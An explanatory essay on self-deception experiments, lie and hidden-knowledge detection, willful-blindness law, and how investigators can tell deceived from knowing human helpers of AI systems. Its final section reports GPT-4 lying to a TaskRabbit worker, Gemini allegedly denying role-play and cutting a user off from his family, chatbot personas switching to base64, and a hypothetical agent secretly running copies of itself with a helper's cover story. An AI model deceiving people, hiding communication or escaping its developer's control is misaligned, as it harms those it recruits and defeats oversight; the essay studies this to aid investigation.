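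According to National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves*, 76 students took a math test, half of them with the answers printed at the bottom. They then predicted their scores on a longer test without answers. Those who had seen the answers expected to get 81%, and the others 72%. Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) describes another experiment, in which students looked over the second test before predicting their scores, so they could see that it had no answers. Those who had seen answers the first time still predicted higher scores, but did no better than the others.

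Chance and colleagues then ran the experiment with new participants, who could earn as much as $20, with more money for doing well on the second test and for making a closer prediction. Those who had seen the answers still predicted scores that were too high, and they earned less as a result, so they probably weren't just boasting.

Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, followed 71 people through four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each, paying 25 cents per correct answer. One group had the answers to the first test only. Their instructions said that they could check their answers but should do their own work. Before each later test, everyone looked over the questions and predicted their score:

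| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw answers to test 1: predicted | – | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Saw answers to test 1: scored | 7.89 | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Never saw answers: predicted | – | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| Never saw answers: scored | 4.51 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

People who had seen the answers overestimated their next score by 1.34 points, and the one after that by 0.66. By the fourth test, their predictions were no longer significantly too high. The other group's predictions were never significantly wrong.

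The people with the answer key scored 3.38 points more than the other group on the first test, but the scores they predicted for the second test were only 0.82 points higher than the other group's predictions. That difference was about three-quarters smaller, so they evidently understood that the answers had helped but underestimated how much.

This could be an ordinary mistake. The students who took the test with the answers in view didn't find out how they would have done without them, whereas the other group did. People who have seen an answer also tend to think they knew it all along, even if they had no chance to cheat. But self-flattery may have contributed too. In one of the 2011 experiments, some students received a certificate for their above-average first score. The certificate raised the predictions of those who had seen the answers but not of those who hadn't.

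Questionnaire scores offer some further evidence of self-flattery. In the 2015 experiment, people with higher enhancement scores overestimated their second score by more (r = 0.40), but only if they had seen the answers. Impression management scores were not significantly related to the error. The answers group had just 36 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the tests, so their test scores may have influenced how they described themselves. The 2011 study found a similar link, but with the denial scale.

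Chance and colleagues define self-deception as a positive belief about oneself that persists despite evidence against it. This definition doesn't require a hidden true belief. The Yale Daily News described a stricter standard, under which researchers would have to show both that a student thought her score reflected her intelligence and that she knew she had cheated. The experiments don't meet that standard, because the researchers inferred cheating from group averages and didn't ask anyone about it. Some students may have looked at the answer key only to check answers they had already chosen, as the instructions allowed.

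### Retractions and later studies

Two of the authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, have had other papers retracted. In 2012, they and three others published a paper on whether people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021, after the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in an experiment on car insurance. Ariely had supplied those data and denied fabricating them. In 2024, he said that a Duke University inquiry had found the data to be false but found no evidence that he falsified them or knowingly used false data.

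In 2023, a Harvard Business School committee concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, including in a different experiment in the 2012 paper. Journals retracted the other three, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the findings. Neither answer-key paper was among the four, and no public finding from either inquiry concerns them. That doesn't show that their data are sound, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results.

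The marketing researcher Sara Loughran Dommer gave 204 people a ten-question IQ test, according to Dolan's *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier, study finds* (2025). For some of them, the correct answer to each question lit up as soon as they had responded. In this group, 43% got a perfect score, compared with nobody in the other group. The people who saw the answers also predicted higher scores on a second test, which they knew would not show the answers. Like Chance and colleagues, Dommer could not tell which individuals had cheated.

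Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, used the design with 47 Chinese students. The students had six seconds to judge which half of a picture contained more dots, or whether the halves were equal. One group saw the answers to the first ten pictures. On the next 50, shown without answers, this group predicted an average of 33.8 correct and got 19.9. The other group predicted 27.0 and got 20.7. Seeing the answers made the students' predictions worse, but the group that saw none was also far too optimistic. The task was so hard that both groups scored only slightly above the 17 or so expected from guessing, so neither had much basis for its predictions. In a second experiment, the groups' predictions no longer differed significantly after the students received negative feedback on the first test.

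*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), another Chinese study, also found that students who had seen answers predicted higher scores. These students rated the tests as less mentally demanding than did students who marked their own papers and could lie about their scores (34 against 62 on a workload scale). Jian and colleagues infer that deceiving oneself takes less effort than lying. But the students who could lie also had to mark their papers, which may have made the whole task seem harder.

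Together, these studies make it fairly likely that seeing the answers inflates people's predictions, whatever happened in Gino's and Ariely's other work. None of the three studies paid people for accurate predictions, so the finding that people overestimate themselves even when it costs them money still depends on the original team's work.

### What an answer key is worth

Chance and colleagues' second 2015 experiment hints that people thought the answer key helped them. Some of the 148 participants had the answers to the first and third tests. They averaged 5.55 on the second test, without answers. After looking over the third test and seeing the key at the bottom, they predicted 6.95, openly expecting the key to help. But after scoring 7.46 with it, they again slightly overestimated themselves on the fourth test, predicting 5.75 and scoring 5.28.

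Researchers could learn more by selling participants the answer key. Suppose Ellen scores 9 with the answers in view and predicts that she will get 8 on the next ten questions without them. At 25 cents per correct answer, a key that adds two correct answers is worth 50 cents to her. If she thinks she has a one in five chance of getting 4 instead of 8, the key is worth 70 cents. If she pays $1.25, she is acting as though she expects to get 5. She might pay extra just to enjoy a perfect score, so researchers would need to compare her with people who also predict 8 but have never seen a key. If she consistently paid much more than they did, while still sincerely predicting 8, she would probably have a lower opinion of her ability than she could report.

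## How well observers, instruments and courts detect what someone knew

When Ellen tells a friend that biology is going fine, he has only her face, voice and words to judge by. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

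The judges spotted 47% of the lies, but they also mistook 39% of the truths for lies. If Ellen's friend is typical, he is about 1.2 times as likely to think she is lying when she is as when she is telling the truth. If he thought the chances were even before he formed that impression, he should now put the chance that she is lying at 55%.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) concludes that people miss lies mainly because liars and honest people behave much alike. Looking for the wrong signs is a smaller problem, though people do tend to suspect anyone who seems incompetent. Teaching Ellen's friend what to look for would therefore not help him much.

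### Software that reads statements

Computers do better with written statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models from 25 years of research. On average, the models would be right 74.4% of the time if half the statements were lies. People who score statements by hand, using checklists of features such as the amount of detail, get about 70% right.

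An accuracy of 74.4% is less useful when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are lying about their grades, and a model correctly classifies 74.4% of the liars and the same share of the honest students. It will flag about 74 liars and 230 honest students, so only about a quarter of the students it flags will be lying.

Even this accuracy may not carry over to Ellen. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues examined were about fake reviews, and only 12% used statements that researchers could fully check. Models were about 5 percentage points less accurate on a new dataset. In some earlier research, models trained to spot lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

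Lies mixed with truth are harder to catch. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best model, a Llama 3 language model fine-tuned for the task, classified 64% of statements correctly. If Ellen is lying, she is probably mixing the lie with truth, since most of what she says about the course may be true.

Large language models did slightly worse than simpler software in the review by Loconte and colleagues. But Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, and in most of the studies they covered, researchers had only prompted the models, without training them to detect lies. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four language models, some newer, on 700 statements. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as people.

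Markowitz and Levine also let the models consult publications on one of seven theories of deception. This left the models' overall accuracy at 54.5%, but the share of statements they called true ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the theory. Stronger models now exist and may do better, so these results don't show the limits of AI.

Loconte and colleagues define deception as trying to convince someone of what "the liar knows to be false". If Ellen sincerely believes she is passing, a perfect detector of such deception would correctly classify her as not lying, but her friend couldn't tell from that result whether she has any hidden knowledge of her grades.

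### Whether self-deception hides the signs

Trivers argues that people who have deceived themselves don't show the nervousness that liars do. Mele replies that a hidden true belief might still make them sweat.

Suppose Ellen is failing but sincerely denies it. If she has no hidden belief that she is failing, she should look like someone who has made an honest mistake. She should look exactly the same if she has such a belief but it never affects her body or voice. If it does affect them, she may look like a liar. A detector that responds to signs of stress could then flag her, but it could not show that her denial was sincere.

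The poor performance of human judges also raises a problem for Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. If people miss about half of all conscious lies, a liar has little to gain by fooling herself first. Laboratory research may understate a liar's risk of being caught, because participants often tell unimportant lies to strangers who can't question them. Friends and family have more chances to notice a change in someone's behavior.

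### The polygraph

A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in a person's breathing, circulation and sweating. Waid and Orne (1982), in *The Physiological Detection of Deception*, describe how a typical examination works:

1. The examiner presents the test as a chance for the suspect to prove her honesty, and discusses the questions with her in advance.
2. The suspect picks a card, hides it and denies having each card in turn. The examiner then identifies it, to convince her that the machine works. Examiners often arrange to know the card beforehand.
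3. The examiner asks about 12 questions, with pauses of 20 to 25 seconds. Some are neutral, such as "Are you in the United States?" Some concern the crime. Others are control questions meant to worry almost anyone, such as whether she has ever stolen anything else.
4. If the suspect responds more strongly to the questions about the crime than to the control questions, the examiner concludes that she is lying.

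The last step is weak because an innocent person can easily see which questions matter, and may fear being accused of a serious crime more than admitting that she once stole a pen. In Horvath's 1977 study, police examiners correctly identified about 75% of deceptive people but also judged 49% of truthful people to be lying. Barland and Raskin reported figures of 98% and 55% in 1973. Deceptive people were therefore only 1.5 times as likely as truthful people to fail the test in the first study, and 1.8 times as likely in the second.

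These studies are old, and the 1977 examiners judged the charts by eye. In 2003, a US National Research Council committee reviewed 57 polygraph studies and concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

Some liars are easier to detect than others. In *Effects of Level of Socialization on Electrodermal Detection of Deception* (Waid, Orne and Wilson, 1979), 15 students memorized six code words and hid this from an examiner, while 15 others had nothing to hide. Each student took four tests. On most of the tests, the liars who escaped detection scored lower on a questionnaire about responsible, rule-abiding behavior. Innocent students who scored higher on it were more likely to appear deceptive, and eight of the 15 innocent students appeared deceptive on at least one test.

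It is unclear how a sincere denier would do on a polygraph. In a 1963 experiment that Waid and Orne describe, Gustafson and Orne showed participants an item and later recorded their responses as the participants sat in silence. The researchers could identify the item from the responses only if they had told the participant to hide it. If the effort to deceive causes most of the response, a person who isn't trying to deceive anyone may pass, whatever she knows. But subjects that matter to people, such as their own names, can cause a response without any effort to deceive, and Ellen's grades may do the same.

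### The concealed information test

The concealed information test, called the guilty-knowledge test in older papers, compares a person's responses to a true detail with those to plausible false ones. Waid and Orne describe a case in which someone had stolen a blue envelope full of money. A suspect claimed not to know its color. The examiner asked twice whether it was brown, red, blue, yellow or gray, and both times the suspect's skin response peaked at "blue". Confronted with the record, the suspect confessed and returned the money.

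An innocent person who doesn't know the color has no reason to respond more to blue than to gray. She could still do so by chance, so the examiner should ask about several details. Suppose there are six questions with five options each, and a suspect fails if she responds most strongly to the true detail on at least four. An innocent person has a one in five chance of doing so on each question, so she will fail 1.7% of the time. If a guilty person responds most strongly to the true detail 70% of the time, she will fail 74% of the time.

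In a 2014 meta-analysis, Ewout Meijer and colleagues found that skin responses separated people who knew the details from people who did not by about 1.5 standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between the two groups would classify roughly 78% of people correctly.

The test detects recognition, which innocent people can show too. A colleague who helped search for the blue envelope, for example, would also know its color. Waid and colleagues cite experiments in which exposure to the material alone produced larger responses, though the 1963 experiment suggests that exposure isn't always enough.

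If a newspaper has printed all six details, an innocent reader may fail the test as often as the thief. If she has seen only three and responds to those as the thief would, her chance of failing still rises from 1.7% to 21%. Examiners therefore need details that only the guilty person could have learned.

For the same reason, the test is better than a polygraph for finding out what Ellen knows. Suppose six failing quiz marks appeared briefly on her phone, and she now sincerely says she knows of no bad marks. An examiner could ask whether the first mark was 41, 44, 47, 50 or 53, and do the same for the others. If Ellen only suspects she did badly, she has little reason to respond more strongly to 47 than to 44. If she responds most strongly to the right mark on four of the six quizzes, her brain has probably kept a record of what she saw.

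The false options have to be as unwelcome as the true one. If the examiner offered 47, 75, 80, 85 and 90, Ellen might respond to 47 because she feared a low mark. Even with well-chosen options, a response would not prove that she believed the mark was hers. She might have seen the same six numbers on a classmate's phone, or her brain might have stored them without her forming a belief about her grades.

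### Willful blindness

Courts usually have to infer what a defendant knew from the circumstances. Under the US doctrine of willful blindness, they can treat someone who deliberately avoided a fact as if she had known it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) sets two requirements:

1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact was true.
2. The defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

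The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, agreed to supply fryers to an American company. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer that was made for a foreign market and had no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer did not infringe any patent he had found.

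The Court ruled 8 to 1 against Pentalpha, but rejected a lower standard that would have made the company liable for ignoring a known risk that a patent existed. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but did not is negligent. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had accepted proof of willful blindness in place of proof of actual knowledge. The ruling could therefore also affect federal criminal cases in which prosecutors must prove knowledge.

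Avoidance alone can't satisfy both requirements. A company that saw only a 20% chance of a patent might also keep quiet to its lawyer about copying, since a favorable letter would still be useful. To find willful blindness, a court needs other evidence of how likely the defendant thought the fact was. In Pentalpha's case, that evidence included its decision to copy a model it knew would lack US patent markings.

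The doctrine also fits self-deception poorly. If Ellen believes she is passing and puts the chance of failure at 0.3, she does not believe failure is highly probable, so she does not meet the first requirement, however carefully she avoids her email. The more completely people deceive themselves, the less likely they are to meet it. A hidden belief might be enough, but Pentalpha's case did not raise the question of whether defendants must be aware of the belief.

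### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

Most US states use some version of the Model Penal Code's categories of mental state. Someone who carries a briefcase of drugs acts knowingly if she is aware that the drugs are there, and recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they are. This distinction is close to that between knowledge and suspicion, and for many crimes it determines whether the defendant is guilty at all.

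In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) had ordinary Americans read short stories about crimes and sort the offenders into categories such as knowing and reckless. The stories stated the offender's state of mind outright, for example that he was aware of a substantial risk of killing the victim. Even so, participants confused knowing and reckless offenders about 45% of the time, according to Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*. They also did not consistently punish knowing offenders more than reckless ones.

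In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tested more than 1,600 further people. Participants still had trouble telling the two states apart when the researchers clarified the language, so unclear wording did not fully explain the difficulty.

People were better at judging whether an offender knew an existing fact, such as what was in a briefcase, than whether he knew what his actions would cause. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) wrote stories that varied the evidence of what a man knew but never described his state of mind. With little or no training, participants mostly applied the categories as the Code intends. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment even where the law usually requires knowledge. A jury that agreed might convict someone who had only suspected the truth.

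In Mott and Solomon's experiments in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had acted "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead. Macleod, in *Belief States in Criminal Law*, argues that people's judgments of what someone "knew" depend on context and moral evaluation. If so, jurors might be more willing to say that Ellen knew she was failing if she had cheated her parents out of tuition money.

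All of these researchers invented their offenders, so they could check whether participants chose the category the story was meant to suggest, but not whether jurors can work out what a real defendant knew.

### A suitcase in a brain scanner

Vilares and colleagues looked for a difference in the brain between knowledge and recklessness. They scanned 40 people who were deciding whether to carry an imaginary suitcase past a checkpoint. Each person saw between one and five suitcases, one of which held valuable content that guards might search for. The computer would choose at random which suitcase the person carried, so someone who saw one suitcase knew she would be carrying the content, while someone who saw five knew there was a 20% chance that she would.

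Half the participants learned how likely a search was before they saw the suitcases, and the other half learned it afterwards. Vilares and colleagues trained software to tell from the brain scans whether a person who had agreed to carry a suitcase was certain of its contents or only aware of a risk. It classified these shares of the scans correctly:

| Certainty compared with | Chance of a search shown first | Suitcases shown first |
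|---|---|---|
| A 20% risk | 71% | 32% |
| A 25% risk | 76% | 34% |
| A 33% risk | 80% | 35% |
| A 50% risk | 55% | 32% |

The software did significantly better than chance only when people already knew the probability of a search, and only for risks of 33% or less. It could not classify the scans of people who saw the suitcases first, although they looked at the same pictures. This is evidence against the possibility that the software was detecting how the number of suitcases on the screen affected the visual parts of the brain. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may have waited until they had all the information before working out the risks.

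The software had the most trouble with cases that a court would also find hard. It did not reliably distinguish scans of people who were certain they were carrying drugs from scans of people who thought there was a 50% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% is much closer to knowing than someone who thinks it is 20%.

Vilares and colleagues warn against using their brain-scanning method in court. They scanned people at the moment of decision, but a trial may come years later. Their participants also knew the exact odds and did not risk prison. The researchers could train the software only because they already knew, from the number of suitcases on the screen, what each person knew.

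### Tests on people who sincerely deny

That last limitation applies to any detector of hidden knowledge. To find out how often it is right, researchers need people who sincerely deny a fact and whom they already know, by some other means, to have hidden knowledge of it. Most of the evidence comes from people who were lying, telling the truth or not denying anything:

| Method | People in the research |
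|---|---|
| Watching and listening | Liars and truthful people |
| Software that reads statements | Mostly liars and truthful people |
| Polygraph | Criminal suspects, and students with or without something to hide |
| Concealed information test | Mostly people hiding something they consciously knew, and people who did not know it |
| Mock jurors | Invented offenders |
| Brain scans | People who openly knew the odds |

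Some researchers train software to detect lies using transcripts of real trials, and they infer from the court's decision who was lying. They would count a guilty defendant who had convinced himself of his innocence as a liar, so a few of the people they labeled liars may have been sincere deniers.

The concealed information test has come closest to passing a trial on sincere deniers. Bauer used a version of it in his 1984 research on prosopagnosia to look for signs that a patient recognized faces he could not consciously identify. There was little doubt that the patient was sincere, and Bauer knew whose faces they were. But the patient had brain damage, so the result doesn't show that the test would work on someone avoiding an unwelcome truth.

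The healthy students in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments were probably sincere, but the researchers could not check whether those who said their own voice was not theirs had recognized it.

Researchers could get closer by adapting Zimmermann's experiment, in which people learned how they had done against three members of their group on an IQ test. A month later, researchers could find people who had lost all three comparisons but sincerely said they remembered no bad result, and measure each person's skin responses to the names of those who had beaten her, mixed with the names of other group members she had met equally often. Merely suspecting that she had done badly would not make her respond more strongly to the names of those who had beaten her. The researchers would also need to test people who had won all three comparisons, to check that the responses came from remembering a loss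 and not just from remembering whom they had been compared with.

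## Telling a deceived helper of an AI system from a knowing one

Someone who helps an AI system may not know that the instructions come from an AI system, and may not know what the help is for. A courier could know either fact without the other. When a helper later says "I had no idea", investigators first have to find out which fact he means.

### People who have acted for AI systems

The best-known case comes from the testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, describes the case briefly, and the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* contains a full log. The model, which could not process images, had to get an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. It used the name Mary and offered a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, $20 to open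 the account. A researcher typed and clicked for the model.

The worker opened the account and later solved a captcha that the model needed to log in. Then he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot that couldn't solve it. The model's written reasoning included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot." The model replied that it had a vision impairment. About five minutes later, the worker solved a second captcha, but it expired before the model could enter his answer.

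It had clearly occurred to him, as a joke or a real suspicion, that he might be dealing with a robot. When he asked, he got a false but plausible answer. Nothing in the log suggests that he knew the truth when he solved the second captcha. We can't tell from the log whether he believed the answer, or whether he would have cared if he hadn't.

In 2026, Felix Johnson asked much the same question as the TaskRabbit worker, but he got an honest answer. He had applied to work at a San Francisco shop where the startup Andon Labs had made an AI agent called Luna the manager. According to SFist (2026), he asked Luna whether he would ever be speaking to a human, and the answer was no. He told NBC News that AI scams on the job site had made him "a bit wary", and that he was very surprised that an AI had hired him. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees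 their pay.

Other people knew they were acting for an AI system but may have misunderstood what they were doing. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts and found people posting manifestos, poems and prompts on behalf of chatbot personas, mostly from ChatGPT. They openly introduced the personas as AI. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models. One reader suggested that the posters thought they were giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the personas had also inflated people's sense of their own importance.

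In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a way of encoding text that hardly anyone can read by eye. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages said. They could have found out in seconds with a free decoder, much as players in the wiggle-room game could have clicked a button. The users may have trusted the personas, lost interest in the details or preferred not to know. Lopez also reports that people who broke away from a persona most often did so because of a lie too blatant to ignore, which is how a deceived helper should react to discovering the truth.

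In the most serious case, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, about two months after he began talking to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. The suit alleges that Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport and destroy all records and witnesses (O'Brien, 2026). *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Gavalas told the chatbot he had gone there armed with knives, but the truck he was waiting for never came.

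Gavalas knew that he was acting for an AI system, and if the suit is right, he also knew that the mission was violent. He apparently didn't know that the story behind it was fiction. According to the complaint, as reported in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), he asked in August whether they were role-playing, and Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". But Jargon found several points in the transcripts where Gemini reminded him that it was a language model engaged in fictitious role play, after which the scenario resumed. Google calls the conversations a lengthy fantasy role play.

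Gavalas drove to an airport with knives, which is strong evidence that he took the mission seriously that day. But the complaint attributes his state of mind to psychosis, so his behavior is a poor guide to what a healthy helper would do.

### How the FBI sorts money mules

None of these accounts describes a helper who later denied knowing what he was part of. Fraud investigators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Money mules are people who move stolen money for criminals, and many of them think they are helping a partner or an employer. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center divides them into three groups in IC3's *Money Mules*, and a U.S. Department of Justice booklet lists further signs of each:

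| Group | State of mind | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Genuinely believes in the romance or the job | Receives money in her own account for someone she has never met |
| Witting | Ignores warning signs or is willfully blind | Carries on after bank staff warn her; opens accounts at several banks in her own name |
| Complicit | Knows her role in the scheme | Advertises her services; recruits other mules |

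The witting group is the hardest to interpret. It could include people who suspect that the money is stolen, people who are almost sure of it, and people who know but won't admit it to themselves. According to the booklet, this group's motive is money or "an unwillingness to acknowledge their role", which could describe self-deception or embarrassment. Witting mules generally start out unwitting, so a mule's state of mind may change between transfers.

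Investigators rely heavily on what a money mule does after a warning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes an annual campaign in which agencies served about 2,970 letters telling people that their actions were facilitating fraud. They charged just over 20 people with knowingly moving victims' money or laundering it. According to SecurityWeek, mules whom the FBI considers unwitting get a stern warning. A letter may be enough to stop them. If a mule carries on, prosecutors can at least show that she had been told she was helping a fraud.

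A helper who was warned may still not have believed the warning. In 2014, Glenda Seim, a Missouri pensioner, began an online relationship with a man she never met, who claimed to be an American with business interests in Nigeria. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Missouri (*Kirkwood resident pleads guilty for identity theft*), she first sent him her own money, then deposited fraudulent checks and passed on most of the proceeds. Banks, wire transfer companies, local police and federal officers all warned her, and banks closed her accounts, but she kept going until 2021. She opened at least eight accounts, the Riverfront Times reported (*Elderly Fraud Victim Turned Money Mule Gets Probation*).

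Seim pleaded guilty to two counts of identity theft. Her record closely fits the FBI's description of a witting mule, but it would also fit a woman who trusted the man she loved more than she trusted the police. A warning can distinguish a deceived helper from a knowing one only if the helper finds the warning more credible than the deceiver.

Some of the people charged in the annual campaign left stronger evidence of what they knew. Prosecutors allege that couriers who collected cash from elderly people often used false names and handed out fake receipts. A courier who thinks his employer is honest has no obvious reason to do either.

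### The evidence applied to one helper

Imagine that Daniel takes an online job with someone called Claire. He rents a storage unit, installs servers that arrive by mail and restarts them when they fail. Claire is an AI agent, and the servers run copies of it that its developer knows nothing about. When the police find the servers, Daniel says he thought he was working for a small software company, and he seems to mean it. He may have known the truth, suspected it or had no idea.

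Daniel never asked what the servers were for. Plenty of employees don't care about that, so his silence alone is weak evidence that he knew. It would be stronger evidence if he had haggled over mileage and asked who would pay for a broken fan, but avoided every question about the software. That would suggest he was at least uneasy, but like Ellen's unopened email, it wouldn't show that he knew. If he had asked in writing what the servers were for, that would be some evidence that he didn't know, unless he asked so that he could show the question to the police later.

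Suppose a friend who works with computers offered to check what the servers were doing, and Daniel told him not to bother. Daniel might have been busy or uninterested. If he invented a reason to keep the friend away, those explanations would be less likely, and the police could reasonably doubt that he was simply deceived. They still couldn't tell whether he suspected the truth or knew it.

Daniel also kept screenshots of Claire's messages in a private folder. If keeping records was a $50 nuisance and lacking them could cost him $50,000 in legal fees, he had reason to keep them if he saw more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of trouble, so a cautious person with no particular suspicion might do the same. IC3 advises people who think they are acting as money mules to keep receipts, contact details and messages for the police. An innocent man who had become worried could therefore have the same folder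 as an accomplice preparing an excuse.

A more expensive hedge could help separate suspicion from knowledge. Suppose Claire offered Daniel either $1,000 at once or $5,000 in a year if the company was still operating, and he took the $1,000. He acted as though the company had less than a 20% chance of lasting the year. But small companies often fail, and he may have needed the money for rent. If he had plenty of savings and was sincerely telling friends that the business was thriving, his choice would be hard to explain unless he had serious doubts. Even then, he might have doubted Claire's finances and never thought about AI.

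The police learn almost nothing if Daniel sweats when they mention the servers, because an innocent helper also has good reason to be frightened. IC3 warns that even unwitting money mules can face prison. A concealed information test would better distinguish knowledge from suspicion. Suppose the copies were in a folder called "Heron" and nobody had told Daniel its name. If he responded more strongly to "Heron" than to the names of other birds, and showed the same pattern for several other details he hadn't been told, he had probably seen what was on the servers. But he might have come across the folder while replacing a disk and not understood what it held.

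His self-deceptive enhancement score would add little, since it would be the same whether Claire had fooled him completely or he had seen through her in the first week.

### Cover stories that ask for secrecy

Deleted messages, evasive answers and false names are much weaker signs of guilt if someone has given the helper an innocent reason for secrecy. Claire might tell Daniel that the company is about to file a patent and that a rival has been spying on its staff. She might then ask him to delete their messages each night, tell his landlord that he is storing furniture and ignore anyone who asks about the servers. If he believes her, he will do all of this with a clear conscience.

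Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of knowing helpers would delete their messages without being asked, compared with 5% of deceived helpers. Deletion then favors knowledge over deception by 12 to 1. If Claire asks them to delete the messages and gives a convincing reason, perhaps 90% of knowing helpers and 75% of deceived ones would do so. Deletion then favors knowledge by only 1.2 to 1.

A cover story can also discredit a warning before it arrives. Gavalas's father might have been able to talk him out of his missions, but the complaint says that Gemini called his father a foreign asset and told Gavalas to cut off contact. It also says that Gemini told Gavalas federal agents were watching his house. Someone who believed all this would avoid his family and the police, as a guilty person might. The alleged instructions for the airport mission included leaving behind "only the untraceable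 ghost of an unfortunate accident", so following them would have meant destroying evidence.

Human swindlers also tell cover stories, and the one told to Seim kept her loyal for years. An AI system can sustain a cover story more easily because it can answer the helper at any hour and produce a new explanation whenever he raises a doubt. In the TaskRabbit case, the AI system claimed to have a vision impairment only after the worker asked whether it was a robot.

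Investigators can still look for secrecy that the story doesn't explain. If Daniel gave his landlord a false name a week before Claire first mentioned a rival, he must have had some other reason. If he also hid things from Claire, such as a second copy of the keys, he probably didn't trust her. To use such evidence, the police need to know exactly what she told him and when.

### What chat logs preserve

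A helper of an AI system often receives his instructions in writing, and the log may survive even if he deletes his copy. It can show what had appeared on his screen before each thing he did. Cox, writing for Vice, quoted the system card's short account of the TaskRabbit case, which ends "The human then provides the results." The log shows that the worker had already solved one captcha before he asked about robots, though readers of the short account could easily assume he had solved none. It also shows that a researcher wrote the step in the model's reasoning that sent the model back to the worker for help.

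The log of the model's reasoning includes its decision to make up an excuse, followed by the excuse. Human fraudsters rarely write down a plan to deceive someone just before doing it. The log is good evidence that the model tried to deceive the worker, though it can't show that the worker was deceived.

Investigators need the whole log because extracts can mislead them in either direction. Gavalas's conversations filled 2,000 printed pages. The Miami Herald quotes a reply from Gemini that appears in the lawsuit: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." Someone who read only that page would conclude that Gemini had thoroughly deceived him, but its reminders that it was a language model, read alone, would suggest that he had heard the truth many times. How much he understood may have depended on whether the denial or a reminder came last, and on how often the story resumed afterwards.

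A log also can't show what a person read or believed. The users who posted the base64 messages could see them but probably couldn't understand them. Daniel may have skimmed Claire's longer messages, or discussed the servers with her by phone. He may have written some of his own messages for the police to find. An AI agent with access to the only copy of the log could have altered it.

The most useful entries are replies that use what the helper has just read. Suppose Claire wrote to Daniel that the servers held copies of an AI model and that its developer must not find out. If Daniel answered "ok", he might not have read the message, or might have taken it for a joke. If he answered that they should move the machines before the developer's audit, he had clearly understood it, though he might still have thought it only probably true. But if he then planned around the developer's movements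 for weeks, and never prepared for the possibility that Claire was joking, knowledge would explain his behavior much better than suspicion would.

### What a positive test would mean

Nobody appears to have tested any method of detecting hidden knowledge on people who helped an AI system, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people have helped AI systems do something harmful, and 50 of them knew what they were doing. A test that flags 80% of those who knew and 10% of those who didn't would flag 40 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or about 30%, would have known.

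The test is better at clearing people. Of the 865 people it doesn't flag, only 10 knew, a little over 1%. The police could sensibly use it to decide whose chat logs to read first, but not whom to charge. If only 10 of the 1,000 helpers had known, the same test would flag 8 of them and 99 others, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would not have known.

Helpers who suspected the truth make the results harder to interpret. Suppose 200 of the 950 who didn't know had a suspicion, and the test flags 70 of them (35%), along with 25 of the 750 who suspected nothing. There are still 95 false alarms, but most now come from people who were worried about what they were doing, and the test flags more of these people than people who knew.

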